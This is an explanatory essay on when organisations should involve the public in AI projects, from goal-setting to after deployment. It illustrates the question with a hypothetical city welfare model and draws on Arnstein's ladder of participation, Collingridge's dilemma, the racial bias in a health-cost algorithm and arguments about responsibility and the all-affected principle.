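# When to involve the public in AI projects: at goal-setting or after deployment

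## The stages of an AI project and what people can change at each

Public participation in artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which people outside a project team influence the team's decisions about an AI system. It ranges from a survey or a public hearing to a residents' board with a veto. Organisations may involve the public before they have settled what the system is for, while engineers are building it, or once it is affecting people's lives. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a growing consensus that the public should have some part in designing AI systems, though projects involve the public in very different ways.

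Affected people are those whose lives a system's outputs influence, whether or not they use it. Stakeholder is a broader term for anyone with an interest in the project, including staff, buyers and developers. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an intergovernmental standard revised in 2024, defines it just as broadly. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that it consulted stakeholders even if it spoke only to its own managers and its software supplier.

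### A city considers a welfare model

In a hypothetical city, the welfare office receives 20,000 applications a year and has enough investigators to check one in ten. An official proposes a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to score each new application. Investigators would then check the applications with the highest scores.

In the goal-setting stage, an organisation decides what problem to address and whether to use AI at all. The office has only a complaint from its auditor that some money goes to people who do not qualify. It could respond by building a model, hiring caseworkers, checking applications at random, or shortening a form that applicants keep getting wrong. It might even conclude that the larger problem is that too many eligible families never receive what the city owes them.

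Problem formulation turns the broad aim into a task that a model can train on and developers can score. The team must choose a target variable, the measurable quantity the model learns to predict, which often stands in for what people care about. The office cares about fraud, but its files record only overpayments that investigators found. Those include honest mistakes, and they come only from applicants whom somebody chose to investigate. A model with this target will partly reproduce the habits of past investigators.

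Next, during data collection, the team decides whether to use data such as housing records, nationality or ten-year-old case notes. *When should you engage?*, the Alan Turing Institute's guide for researchers and developers, points out that members of the public may disagree about which data it is acceptable to collect, and how. During model building, engineers choose a type of model and its inputs. These choices affect whether a caseworker can later explain to an applicant why the system flagged her.

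Testing involves choosing the cut-off score at which the model flags an application, and test results alone can't settle that choice. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 applications contain an overpayment. With a low cut-off, the model flags 2,000 applications and catches 600 of the overpayments, so 1,400 people are investigated needlessly. With a higher cut-off, it flags 500 and catches 250, so 250 people are investigated needlessly. Which is better depends on how much an investigation harms the person investigated, and applicants probably know more about that than engineers do.

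A pilot is a limited trial on real cases before full use, here three months in one district office. Unlike testing on old records, a pilot can delay someone's rent money. Deployment is the start of regular use on real people or cases. Monitoring then means tracking errors, complaints and any loss of accuracy as the rules and the applicants change. Retirement is the end of the system's use.

| Stage | What the city decides | What a resident consulted then could still alter |
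|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | Which problem to address, and by what means | Anything, including "do not use AI" or "look for unpaid entitlements instead" |
| Problem formulation | The target variable, and what a flag leads to | Whether the model looks for fraud, any overpayment or underpayment; whether a flag brings an investigation or an offer of help |
| Data collection | Which records to use, from which agencies and years | The exclusion of sensitive records; the repair of known gaps and errors |
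| Model building | The type of model and its inputs | Whether staff can explain a flag; which inputs are off limits |
| Testing | Which errors to measure, for which groups, and the cut-off score | The cut-off; the list of groups whose error rates the team compares |
| Pilot | Where to run it, for how long, and what would count as failure | The stopping rule; protection for applicants in the trial |
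| Deployment | Staff procedures, notices and appeals | The appeal route; the wording of the notice that tells applicants about the model |
| Monitoring | What to track, and when to adjust or suspend the system | Individual errors; the cut-off, if the office is willing to revisit it |
| Retirement | When to stop, and what comes next | The review of past decisions; the fate of the data; the replacement |

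The right-hand column shows what a project plan normally leaves open. In principle, the city could scrap its model in the third year and start again with a shorter form, but going back gets harder as the project advances. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects.

Real projects do not always follow the order in the table. The OECD, whose own list of phases runs from "plan and design" to "retire/decommission", cautions that the phases often repeat and need not come in sequence, and that an operator may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) adds that teams routinely return to earlier stages after disappointing training results. Abandonment, a wider term than retirement, is an organisation's decision to stop building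 or using an AI system, and it can come at any stage.

Published lists of stages also begin at different points. MinBZK, the Dutch interior ministry, has compared more than ten. Some start with "business understanding", one with a question, and the City of Amsterdam's with a request from management. Gilman's *Democratizing AI*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, starts earlier, with the decision to adopt an AI tool. A team whose list begins with a request from management, or with planning and design, has no obvious point at which to hear that residents would rather not have the system. Mushkani and colleagues propose adding one, an opening phase of "co-framing" in which citizens and specialists agree on a definition of the problem, a first register of risks and a plan for participation.

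An objection raised at the planning stage can change what gets built. In a teaching example from the Alan Turing Institute, researchers at a news organisation want to study whether the emotional tone of machine-written articles sways readers' views on public policy. Prospective participants call the idea emotional manipulation, so the researchers drop the plan and work with the participants to design a different system, in which AI assists a human journalist. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but the same objection could hardly have had that result after publication.

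Early participation means participation before the organisation has fixed its goal, and late participation means participation after deployment. Most stages in the table fall between the two. When a resident comments on the cut-off during testing, for example, it is clearer to name the stage.

### Timing and power

Residents may have no influence over a choice even while it is still open. *The Effects of Public Participation* (2008), a US National Academies review of research on environmental decisions, treats timing and influence as separate dimensions of participation, alongside breadth (who takes part) and intensity (how much time and effort they and the organisers put in). The review also warns that the available research does not always distinguish among these dimensions. If organisers who invite people early also tend to share more power, researchers may mistakenly attribute the effects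 of sharing power to early involvement.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a catalogue of 131 participatory AI projects, records when people participate separately from how much influence they have. It includes only projects with a documented mechanism through which people can influence decisions, and leaves out user testing without such influence. By that standard, a hearing that cannot change anything is not participation, however early it takes place. In everyday usage, participation also includes consultation, in which people give their views but the organisation makes the decision.

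Most attempts to grade participants' power go back to *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which ranks eight kinds of participation by how much say citizens have over the outcome. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. The two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, are "non-participation" because officials use committees and meetings to win support for their plans or to correct participants' attitudes. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein called these tokenism, since people may hear and speak, or even sit on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three rungs give citizens real power. In a partnership, citizens negotiate with officials and share decisions. Under delegated power they have the dominant say over a plan or programme,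 and under citizen control they govern it.

Arnstein knew that her ladder was crude. She wrote that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc and that the real world might need 150 rungs. One of her cases shows that consultation can do more than its low position on the ladder suggests. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which few others in the neighbourhood would do. Although the residents had no vote, the planners changed the project's aim and agreed to create credit institutions instead.

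For AI, Delgado and colleagues condensed Arnstein's ladder and later work on participation into four modes. The welfare model can illustrate each.

- Consult: people state preferences. The city sends applicants a survey asking them to rank three possible cut-offs.
- Include: people deliberate over options that somebody else has drawn up. A panel of applicants spends two days discussing the same three cut-offs and advises the city.
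- Collaborate: people help create the options. Applicants and engineers draft several designs together, and one of them goes forward.
- Own: people shape the process as well as the outcome. A residents' organisation decides what question to ask, how to answer it and whether the city should have a model.

The first two modes are both consultation in the ordinary sense, because the city still decides. Delgado and colleagues found mostly consultation in the 80 research papers they examined, but they do not present ownership as the right aim for every project. They also ask a separate question, "what is on the table?", and the answer depends partly on timing. Applicants could fully own the design of the notice, for example, and have no say over the model. A more recent proposal, *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), replaces the ladder with a checkerboard that has depth of participation on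 one axis and scope on the other. Different people can then take part in different ways at once, and no one has to move up to a deeper level.

### Early without power, late with it

Suppose the city holds a public meeting in the goal-setting stage, before anyone has contacted a supplier. Most speakers oppose a model and ask for a shorter form. Officials thank them and file a summary, and a month later the director commissions the model. Every option was open when the residents spoke, but they had no power to choose among them. They had what psychologists call voice, the chance to state one's view to whoever decides.

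In another version, the city consults nobody until the model has run for a year. A local law then gives a panel of applicants the right to suspend it. The panel reads the monitoring figures, finds 1,400 fruitless investigations and votes to suspend the model. This participation comes too late to give anyone back the weeks spent under investigation, but the panel has more power than the people at the early meeting had, because its decision is binding. Mushkani and colleagues propose community vetoes of this kind throughout a project.

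Arnstein described two real cases that roughly fit this pattern. Officials in New Haven, Connecticut, called a meeting about a proposed application for Model Cities planning money. Residents demanded to know why they had not helped draft it. The director replied that this was just a request for funds and that they would be involved later, then asked for a show of hands on each component, including whether people favoured a health clinic. In Philadelphia, the city had already written more than 400 pages when it asked community leaders to endorse them. The leaders threatened a protest and won a couple of weeks to review the text. They returned with a new section on citizen participation, which the city adopted word for word. As a result, the residents' organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and the city could not send any plan to its council until the two sides had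 negotiated their differences.

Philadelphia's residents joined after the drafting but before the programme began, and they gained far more than the people at the New Haven meeting. New Haven's residents later gained even more. Their anger at that meeting and others like it contributed to a demand for control, and a neighbourhood corporation eventually won the right to prepare the entire plan.

In both cities residents had to push for a role in the decisions. Arnstein found that about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so after angry demands from citizens. Gilman recounts a similar case in Brooklyn in 2019, when a landlord planned to replace tenants' keys with facial recognition and dropped the plan after the tenants protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint. People who are invited early may still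 have no say in whether a tool is used. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), several public-sector interviewees said legislation already required the AI tools they were working on, so stakeholders could discuss only how to use them.

Whether it matters when the public participates, apart from how much power participants have, depends on three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

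1. A share in setting a project's goals bears on who is responsible for the results. If residents help the city choose a model and it then flags the wrong people, their part in the choice changes who must answer for the harm.
2. Late consultation leaves people little they can change. Gilman holds a version of this view: once an organisation has made its decision, the public struggles to affect it, and participation can become tokenistic.
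3. Organisations should evaluate a project in stages from the start. Staged evaluation means assessment at a series of decision gates, fixed points at which someone must approve, change or stop the project before it goes on. The first gate asks whether the goal is right, which in the welfare office would mean before anyone has chosen a target variable.

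## Why choices get harder to change as knowledge improves

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the technology policy researcher David Collingridge, is the best-known statement of the claim that late consultation leaves people little they can change. Collingridge reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still alter the technology. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. His example, which Croy (1996) discusses in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, cars had become very hard to change.

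Collingridge called this hardening entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) points out that people also grow accustomed to a technology and build social practices around it, which makes it harder to change for reasons beyond money. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw two further obstacles from his work. Competitors focus on improving the established technology and stop exploring alternatives, and experts with a stake in it find ways to avoid criticism.

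Generative AI, which produces text and images, fits the pattern because many of its risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that continuous deployment in high-stakes sectors makes the dilemma worse, since people may recognise the consequences only after serious harm.

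### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He assumed that people would make mistakes and advised them to prefer "corrigible" decisions, in which a mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply, does little damage and costs little to undo. In practice this means choosing options with low fixed costs, keeping several alternatives available, and favouring systems that still work tolerably well when a guess turns out to be wrong. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units and heavy capital needs. His case studies included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle.

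The hypothetical welfare office could follow this advice by renting software for a year instead of signing a five-year contract, and by keeping some investigators on random checks. These checks would preserve an alternative to the model and turn up overpayments among applicants it had scored as safe, which may be the quickest way to learn that the model is wrong.

As a remedy, Collingridge proposed that public debate about a technology continue for as long as possible, with interest groups sharing power and each holding a veto. But as Genus and Stirling note, he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people would gain any influence over much more powerful officials and firms.

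Collingridge admitted that flexibility is generally expensive. Croy objects that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so nobody could say how much to spend on flexibility. He adds that the mistakes might turn out to be trivial, or the problem too urgent to wait. Croy argues instead that prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than their great-grandparents could forecast those of a petrol one. He therefore asks only that some of the alternatives under development be corrigible.

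That seems right for most public-sector AI. A city considering a welfare model today is closer to the electric car than to the car of 1908, because other governments have already tried such models. Its officials and residents can foresee some of the likely failures. But a goal that residents helped to choose early on can become as entrenched as one chosen by a director. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends building revision and rollback into AI policy from the outset, and cautions that early interventions can themselves set a course that is difficult to correct later.

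### How an AI project hardens

Suppose the welfare office chooses confirmed overpayments as its target variable. The team asks for records that might predict overpayments, such as housing and earnings files, and signs agreements with the agencies that hold them. Nobody gathers records of families who qualify for help but never apply, because predicting overpayments doesn't require them. When the engineers choose a model, they are limited to those the available records can support. They can no longer choose a model that finds unpaid entitlements, even though nobody decided against one.

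The city then makes commitments beyond the data. Its contract with the supplier specifies how accurately the system must predict overpayments. Investigators plan their weeks around the list of flagged applications, and the office reassigns the caseworkers who used to read forms by hand. By the third year the city has also spent money it cannot recover. In principle these sunk costs should not affect its next decision, but a director who defended the budget before the council will be reluctant to reopen the question.

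In real projects, teams often have the data before they choose the target. Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months of fieldwork with the data science team of a large US company in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected leads (the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car) and sold them to dealers. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of its leads. Staff agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance, so the task was to match each borrower with the right dealer.

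Few dealers shared their lending decisions, however, and the data scientists concluded they could not do the matching. CarCorp did have approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads. Market analysis and word of mouth in the trade suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a borrower's chances. A good lead therefore came to mean a person with a score above 500, and the task became predicting who had one.

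The change meant that borrowers with scores below 500 might never reach a dealer, even if dealers had financed similar people before. Under the matching version, nearly all borrowers had some chance of reaching one. Passi and Barocas point out that nobody at CarCorp explicitly debated which version was fairer. The available data, the price of buying more and the needs of the business determined the choice. Passi and Barocas do not say that matching was fairer, since it would have followed the dealers' existing biases. The company eventually halted the project because the model could do little better than chance at sorting borrowers with scores near 500.

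Data scientists in education and healthcare describe similar habits. The fifteen interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) built target variables from the data they had. They cared about validity (whether the target captured what they wanted to measure), but traded it off against the target's simplicity, its predictability, whether it would carry over to other settings, and the resources it required. When a target failed, they often replaced it, and sometimes they abandoned the project. Most existing software toolkits help only after someone has specified the target.

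These two studies show that a project's target can stay open well into the work, so a resident who joins during problem formulation may not be too late. But at CarCorp the target changed mostly for practical reasons, and a borrower who objected on grounds of fairness would have had to raise a subject that was not under discussion. Passi and Barocas also quote an earlier warning that teams "only rarely" re-examine such decisions critically.

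Testing may not reveal a bad target either. Passi and Barocas explain that developers usually test a model on data labelled the same way as its training data. If investigators wrongly recorded some honest applicants as overpaid, a model that flags similar applicants will score well on the test. Knowledge improves as a project advances only if somebody compares the model's results with something outside its own data.

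### Health cost in place of health need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) made such a comparison in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using an algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 patients of a large academic hospital. US health systems used the algorithm to select patients with complex health needs for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Since no record contains a patient's "need", the developers had trained the algorithm to predict what each patient's care would cost.

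The choice seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more. But the health system spent on average $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients tended to receive lower scores. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had ranked equally, the Black share of the automatically enrolled group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

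Tuning the model could not have fixed this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. The model already excluded race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Doctors had the final say over many enrolments but corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

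Statisticians have partial remedies for a bad proxy. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) models the gap between the proxy and the true outcome, which improves accuracy when much is already known about how the proxy was measured. Stanford Law School's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* describes a study in which a simpler model that left out some of the data found more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients. Both remedies require someone to suspect first that the proxy is flawed.

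It was not too late to change the hospital algorithm's target, even after developers had deployed it nationwide. Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on its own records of 3.7 million patients. Together they kept the same data sources and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. In tests, this reduced how much sicker Black patients were than White patients with the same scores by 84%.

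The repair needed unusual conditions, though. The researchers had rare access to the algorithm's inputs, predictions and eventual outcomes, the manufacturer was willing to work with them, and the care programme kept its purpose. Before the repair, patients who should have qualified had gone without the extra help. The error could have been found before deployment, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. Someone who knew this could have objected before any engineer trained a model, but it is unclear whether a panel of patients would have done so.

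### A toy calculation

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between knowledge and control. Suppose the chance that someone has noticed a particular flaw in a project rises from 30% at goal-setting to 95% at deployment, while the chance that the organisation can still fix it falls from 100% to 10%. The design stage, between these two points, covers everything from problem formulation to testing.

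| Stage | Noticed by then | Still fixable | Caught and fixed if people are asked only then | Added if people are asked at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | 30% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Design | 50% | 60% | 30% | 20% × 60% = 12% |
| Pilot | 80% | 30% | 24% | 30% × 30% = 9% |
| Deployment | 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 15% × 10% = 1.5% |

The fourth column is the second multiplied by the third. The last column counts only newly noticed flaws, which are 30% of all flaws at goal-setting, another 20% during design, and so on. Asking the public at every stage therefore fixes 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.015, or 52.5%, of flaws. A single round at goal-setting fixes 30%, the same as a single round during design. An organisation that can run only two rounds does best with goal-setting and the pilot, which together fix 45%.

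The arithmetic rests on several assumptions:

- A flaw that is easy to notice is no easier or harder to fix than any other.
- People asked for the first time at a late stage notice everything that earlier participants would have noticed.
- The organisation gets one attempt at each flaw, as soon as somebody reports it.
- Every flaw matters equally, and consultation costs nothing.
- The organisation fixes whatever it can.

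The last assumption is generous. If officials act on only a quarter of the complaints they hear at goal-setting, that round fixes 7.5% of flaws, less than the 9.5% a panel with binding powers would fix after deployment. The calculation also leaves out the harm a flaw does before anyone repairs it, and counting that harm would favour earlier rounds.

Late consultation works better under other assumptions. If 95% of flaws are noticed by deployment, a single late round fixes more flaws than a single round at goal-setting as soon as the chance of a late fix exceeds about 32%. For a confusing letter to welfare applicants, the chance would be well above that. Suppose the chance of noticing the problem is 5, 20, 70 and 95% at the four stages, since at first there is no letter to read, and the chance of fixing it is 100, 95, 90 and 85%. One round after deployment then fixes about 81% of such flaws,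 while one round at goal-setting fixes 5%. Asking at all four stages fixes 85.5%, which hardly justifies three more rounds of meetings.

If flaws never become easier to fix with time, asking the public at every stage can't do worse than asking once. How much the extra consultation adds depends on the kind of flaw. Even within one project, the letter and the choice of target variable may call for participation at different times.

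### Easy updates and fixed purposes

One objection is that software is easier to change than a car. A company can send a new version to every user overnight, so a 10% chance of fixing a flaw after deployment seems far too low. The health algorithm supports this objection, since its developers could change the target and keep most of the system.

But a system's code can change without changing its purpose. The welfare office could retrain its model every month, and each version would still search for overpayments. Kusner and Loftus made a similar point about predictive policing in a 2020 comment in *Nature*, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They wrote that a more accurate model would not resolve many of the ethical concerns about the criminal legal system. Some problems should not be handled by gathering more data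 and automating decisions.

A late fix takes more than engineering. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, controlling a risk requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Easy updates help with the technical part, but to turn a search for overpayments into a search for unpaid entitlements, the city would also need new data agreements, a new contract and staff trained to offer help. It would need a director willing to tell the council that the programme will now pay out more money than it recovers. AI also depends on vast infrastructure and complex supply chains, which *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists among the causes of lock-in.

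The objection therefore holds for cut-off scores, notices and even some target variables, if the system's owner cooperates. It is much weaker when people oppose the system's purpose.

### Judging what does not yet exist

Scholars of technology call public involvement "upstream" engagement when it takes place before a technology has a settled form. Critics of upstream engagement can use Collingridge's own reasoning to argue that if experts cannot foresee what a technology will do, there is no reason to expect residents to.

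Genus and Stirling discuss a "mid-stream" alternative, in which people from several disciplines work out what a technology is for while developers are still shaping it. They also report the opposite complaint, that upstream events remain marginal because institutions make the key commitments elsewhere, often at an even earlier stage, so public involvement that seems early still comes too late.

There is some evidence that people struggle to judge unfamiliar things. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) note in *The Science Fiction Science Method* that people find it hard to predict their own feelings even in familiar situations, and that predicting their feelings about an imaginary technology in an imaginary future must be harder. People's answers may also depend on the role they answer in. In earlier surveys about driverless cars, people answering as citizens wanted the cars to save as many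 lives as possible in an unavoidable crash, but as consumers they preferred cars that put their passengers first.

Rahwan and colleagues still think it is worth asking the public early, with better methods. They recommend experiments that simulate a future technology and record how people behave as well as what they say. They cite genetically modified foods, which came to market in the 1990s and met public opposition that surprised companies and regulators. The mistrust has lasted some thirty years, though the researchers concede that nobody can show earlier studies would have prevented it. They also cite experiments from about a decade ago on whether people cooperate with self-interested machines, which seemed speculative until conversational agents such as ChatGPT spread.

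A simulation can be simple. *FairTargetSim* (2024) presents an interactive tool that lets users define two target variables for a hiring model, using real data from psychological tests. The tool builds a model for each target and shows how the two differ in fairness and performance. Before the city bought anything, a similar tool could show welfare applicants who would be flagged by a model built to detect fraud and who would be flagged by one built to detect any overpayment.

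The value of asking people early also depends on the question. Applicants would have to predict how they would feel about a computer scoring their claims, and the critics are right to doubt those answers, but they can remember what goes wrong when they apply for help. Denver's residents could tell planners why they used expensive local shops without having to imagine any new technology. At goal-setting, an organisation mainly needs to know whether it has understood the problem, and people who live with the problem can often say. They cannot say how long an investigation will delay the rent once the model is choosing the cases, or whether caseworkers will trust its scores too readily, so the city would need a pilot to find out.

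## Goal-setting and responsibility for the results

One reason to ask applicants early is that they know things about the welfare office that its officials do not. Another is what the city owes them, because any system it chooses will make mistakes that harm some people. If those people helped choose the system, they may also have to answer for its mistakes. Whether they should depends on what "responsible" means.

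*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish several senses of responsibility. People can be responsible because they caused something, because their role gives them duties, because the law makes them liable, or because they deserve moral blame. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines a further idea, accountability, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A council committee that questions the welfare director and can cut the office's budget is a forum in this sense.

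### What early participation changes

An actor is causally responsible for an event if it is one of the event's causes. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. Suppose the welfare office hands its decision to a board of seven applicants, four votes are enough, and five vote for the model. Any one of the five could have voted no without changing the outcome, but each vote was a necessary part of some group of four that was enough, so all five helped to cause the choice. The two who voted against it did not, and neither did the people at a public meeting whose views the director ignored. Early participation makes people a cause of the results only if they had some influence. Their influence does not make the city any less causally responsible, because causal responsibility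 is not a fixed amount divided among the causes.

Responsibility that comes with a role is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and duties attached to a position. Inviting residents early can give them a new role, such as drawing up the list of options. Porter and colleagues think a role should be clearly stated, suit the circumstances, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A panel told to "make sure the model is fair", with no access to the data and no statistician, has a vague task that nobody could carry out. The city keeps all its existing duties and must also respond to what the panel tells it.

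Porter and colleagues set stricter conditions for blame, which people deserve only if they caused the event, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. People have the most control at goal-setting but can foresee the least, so residents who took part in good faith will seldom deserve much blame for what follows. Early participation can leave officials more open to blame. If applicants warn the director that the files record honest mistakes as overpayments, and the model then flags people for honest mistakes, the director can no longer claim not to have known.

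According to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, accountability mostly comes after the event, even if officials act with the later questioning in mind. A meeting at goal-setting is therefore not itself accountability, since there is no conduct to judge yet, but a later forum can judge officials against what they promised and what residents warned about at the meeting. Residents who chose the goal would be reviewing their own decision if they later sat on the panel that examines the results, so a city that gives some residents a binding vote at the start should find others for the review.

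None of this moves responsibility from the city to its residents. Showing that the city has to consult them at all would take a separate argument.

### An argument for hearing people before the choice

1. A project's goal determines who bears its risks.
2. Those who choose the goal must be able to justify it to the people who bear the risks.
3. A justification offered after the choice cannot alter the choice.
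4. Those who choose the goal should therefore hear affected people first.

A project's goal largely determines its risks. A model built to find overpayments exposes honest applicants to needless investigations, while one built to find unpaid entitlements exposes them to a needless letter offering help. But the cut-off score also affects how many people the office investigates needlessly, and the hospital algorithm had a bad target variable despite its sound goal. This is a reason to consult the public when the team sets the goal and again when it picks a target variable and a cut-off.

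The duty to justify a goal to those at risk is a modest moral claim, because it does not require their agreement. The office can justify its checks to a cheat who would rather not have them. It needs a reason that an honest applicant could accept for risking a needless investigation, such as protecting the fund that pays her. Someone who judges policies only by their total benefit would reject even this modest duty, and say that a goal with good enough results needs no separate justification to the losers.

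A bigger difficulty is that the office could meet the duty without speaking to anyone. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) discusses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's test for valid norms, which is whether everyone affected could accept them in a rational discussion. That discussion is hypothetical, and officials could likewise imagine what applicants would say and find it satisfactory. The argument needs an extra premise, that people are usually better judges of their own interests than officials are. The political philosopher Robert Goodin treats this as the normal assumption in *Democratically Binding* (2011), except for people who cannot judge or act for themselves. Denver's planners, who thought residents needed lessons in shopping, show why the assumption is reasonable.

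Having to justify a goal after deployment can still make a difference. Outside scrutiny led the hospital algorithm's manufacturer to work on a new target. Officials who expect hard questions afterwards may also choose more carefully beforehand, so a city with a strong audit committee has less need of early hearings than one whose director answers to nobody. But a late explanation can alter the goal only if the organisation is still able and willing to revise it. It becomes less able to do so as the project advances, but its willingness matters just as much at an early hearing.

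Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten made that condition part of *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), an influential account of how to govern new science and technology. They wanted responsibility to mean more than assigning liability after harm occurs. Their framework has four parts: anticipation (asking what might happen), reflexivity (examining one's own assumptions and the limits of one's knowledge), inclusion (bringing in people from outside) and responsiveness (changing direction in response to what one learns). Only inclusion is participation. The welfare office could anticipate a good deal by reading about other governments' models. In examining its own assumptions, it might ask why a complaint about overpayments reached the director's desk when nobody had complained about unpaid entitlements. If it held a public meeting and ignored the conclusions,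 it would be practicing inclusion without responsiveness.

With these changes, the argument supports hearing from people who face serious risks before the organisation settles on its goal, and answering them, but it does not support giving them a veto.

### Who has a claim to be heard

A more ambitious argument is that affected people have a right to take part, whether or not they know anything useful. Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray trace the idea to a maxim in Justinian's Roman law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but noted that its consequences could be strange. For example, a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that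 people there should vote in US elections.

Goodin's influential 2007 article, *Enfranchising All-Affected Interests*, showed that the principle of giving a say to everyone affected by a decision breaks down if "affected" means affected by the decision actually taken, because nobody knows who that is until the decision is made. In Lagerspetz's example, one option would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only those actually affected may take part, A is entitled to a say only if the first option is chosen, and B only if the second is, although both had something at stake. Goodin therefore extends the principle to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.

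When a city welfare office decides to use a model to look for overpayments rather than unpaid entitlements, the people affected appear to be the applicants whom the model scores. Families who never applied seem unaffected, so nobody would think to consult them, but they lose the chance that the office will find benefits they are owed. An organisation that waits until deployment to consult affected people will identify them from the goal it has already chosen. Late consultation can therefore reach the wrong people, regardless of how much those consulted can still change.

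Goodin's version also includes far too many people. The city could spend any dollar or hour on something else, so almost anyone might be affected, and Goodin accepts that ideally virtually everyone would vote on virtually everything. Lagerspetz objects that philosophers wanted the principle for drawing boundaries, and this version provides none. Including people with no stake can also do harm. If a decision matters to a thousand people and a million others vote on it, Goodin expects the million to vote at random and cancel one another out, but Lagerspetz expects them to vote on prejudice, trivial interests or a wish to run other people's lives. That might well happen in a city-wide referendum on checking welfare claims.

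Narrower versions of the principle are more useful to an AI project. One counts only the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the body has the authority and capacity to make. For the city, that would cover unpaid entitlements but leave out most of the world. Fung and Gray describe versions that give people a say in proportion to their stake, or influence short of a vote. They also suggest using the principle as a "tripwire" that gives officials a reason to investigate when they notice that a decision harms people with no influence over it. Goodin, in a later chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), ties voting rights to how often, how deeply and how certainly people affect one another, and leaves the question of what should go to a vote to other principles. By that standard, people who depend on the welfare office for their rent have an unusually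 strong claim to be heard.

### Four objections

Participants may end up with the blame, since a director whose model has failed can tell the newspapers that applicants chose it. Porter and colleagues describe a similar pattern, the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an accident takes the blame for failures elsewhere. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. The driver had been negligent, but there were also well-documented engineering failures.

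Some experimental evidence suggests that blame can shift towards victims. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping with a voice cloned from the victim's TikTok videos. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that a machine cannot legally be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide all the fault among the victim, the user and the deployer. Where jurors had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the method of calculation. The experiment did not involve people who had helped to plan a system, so it can only suggest what might happen to them.

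Such blame would usually be undeserved. Applicants who advised on a goal did not run the model, could not foresee most of its faults and had no special duty to guard against them. But others may still blame them. The city can reduce this risk by leaving the final decision with a named official and by not asking participants to endorse the result, though this also keeps power with the official. Residents who insist on a binding vote bear some responsibility for how they use it.

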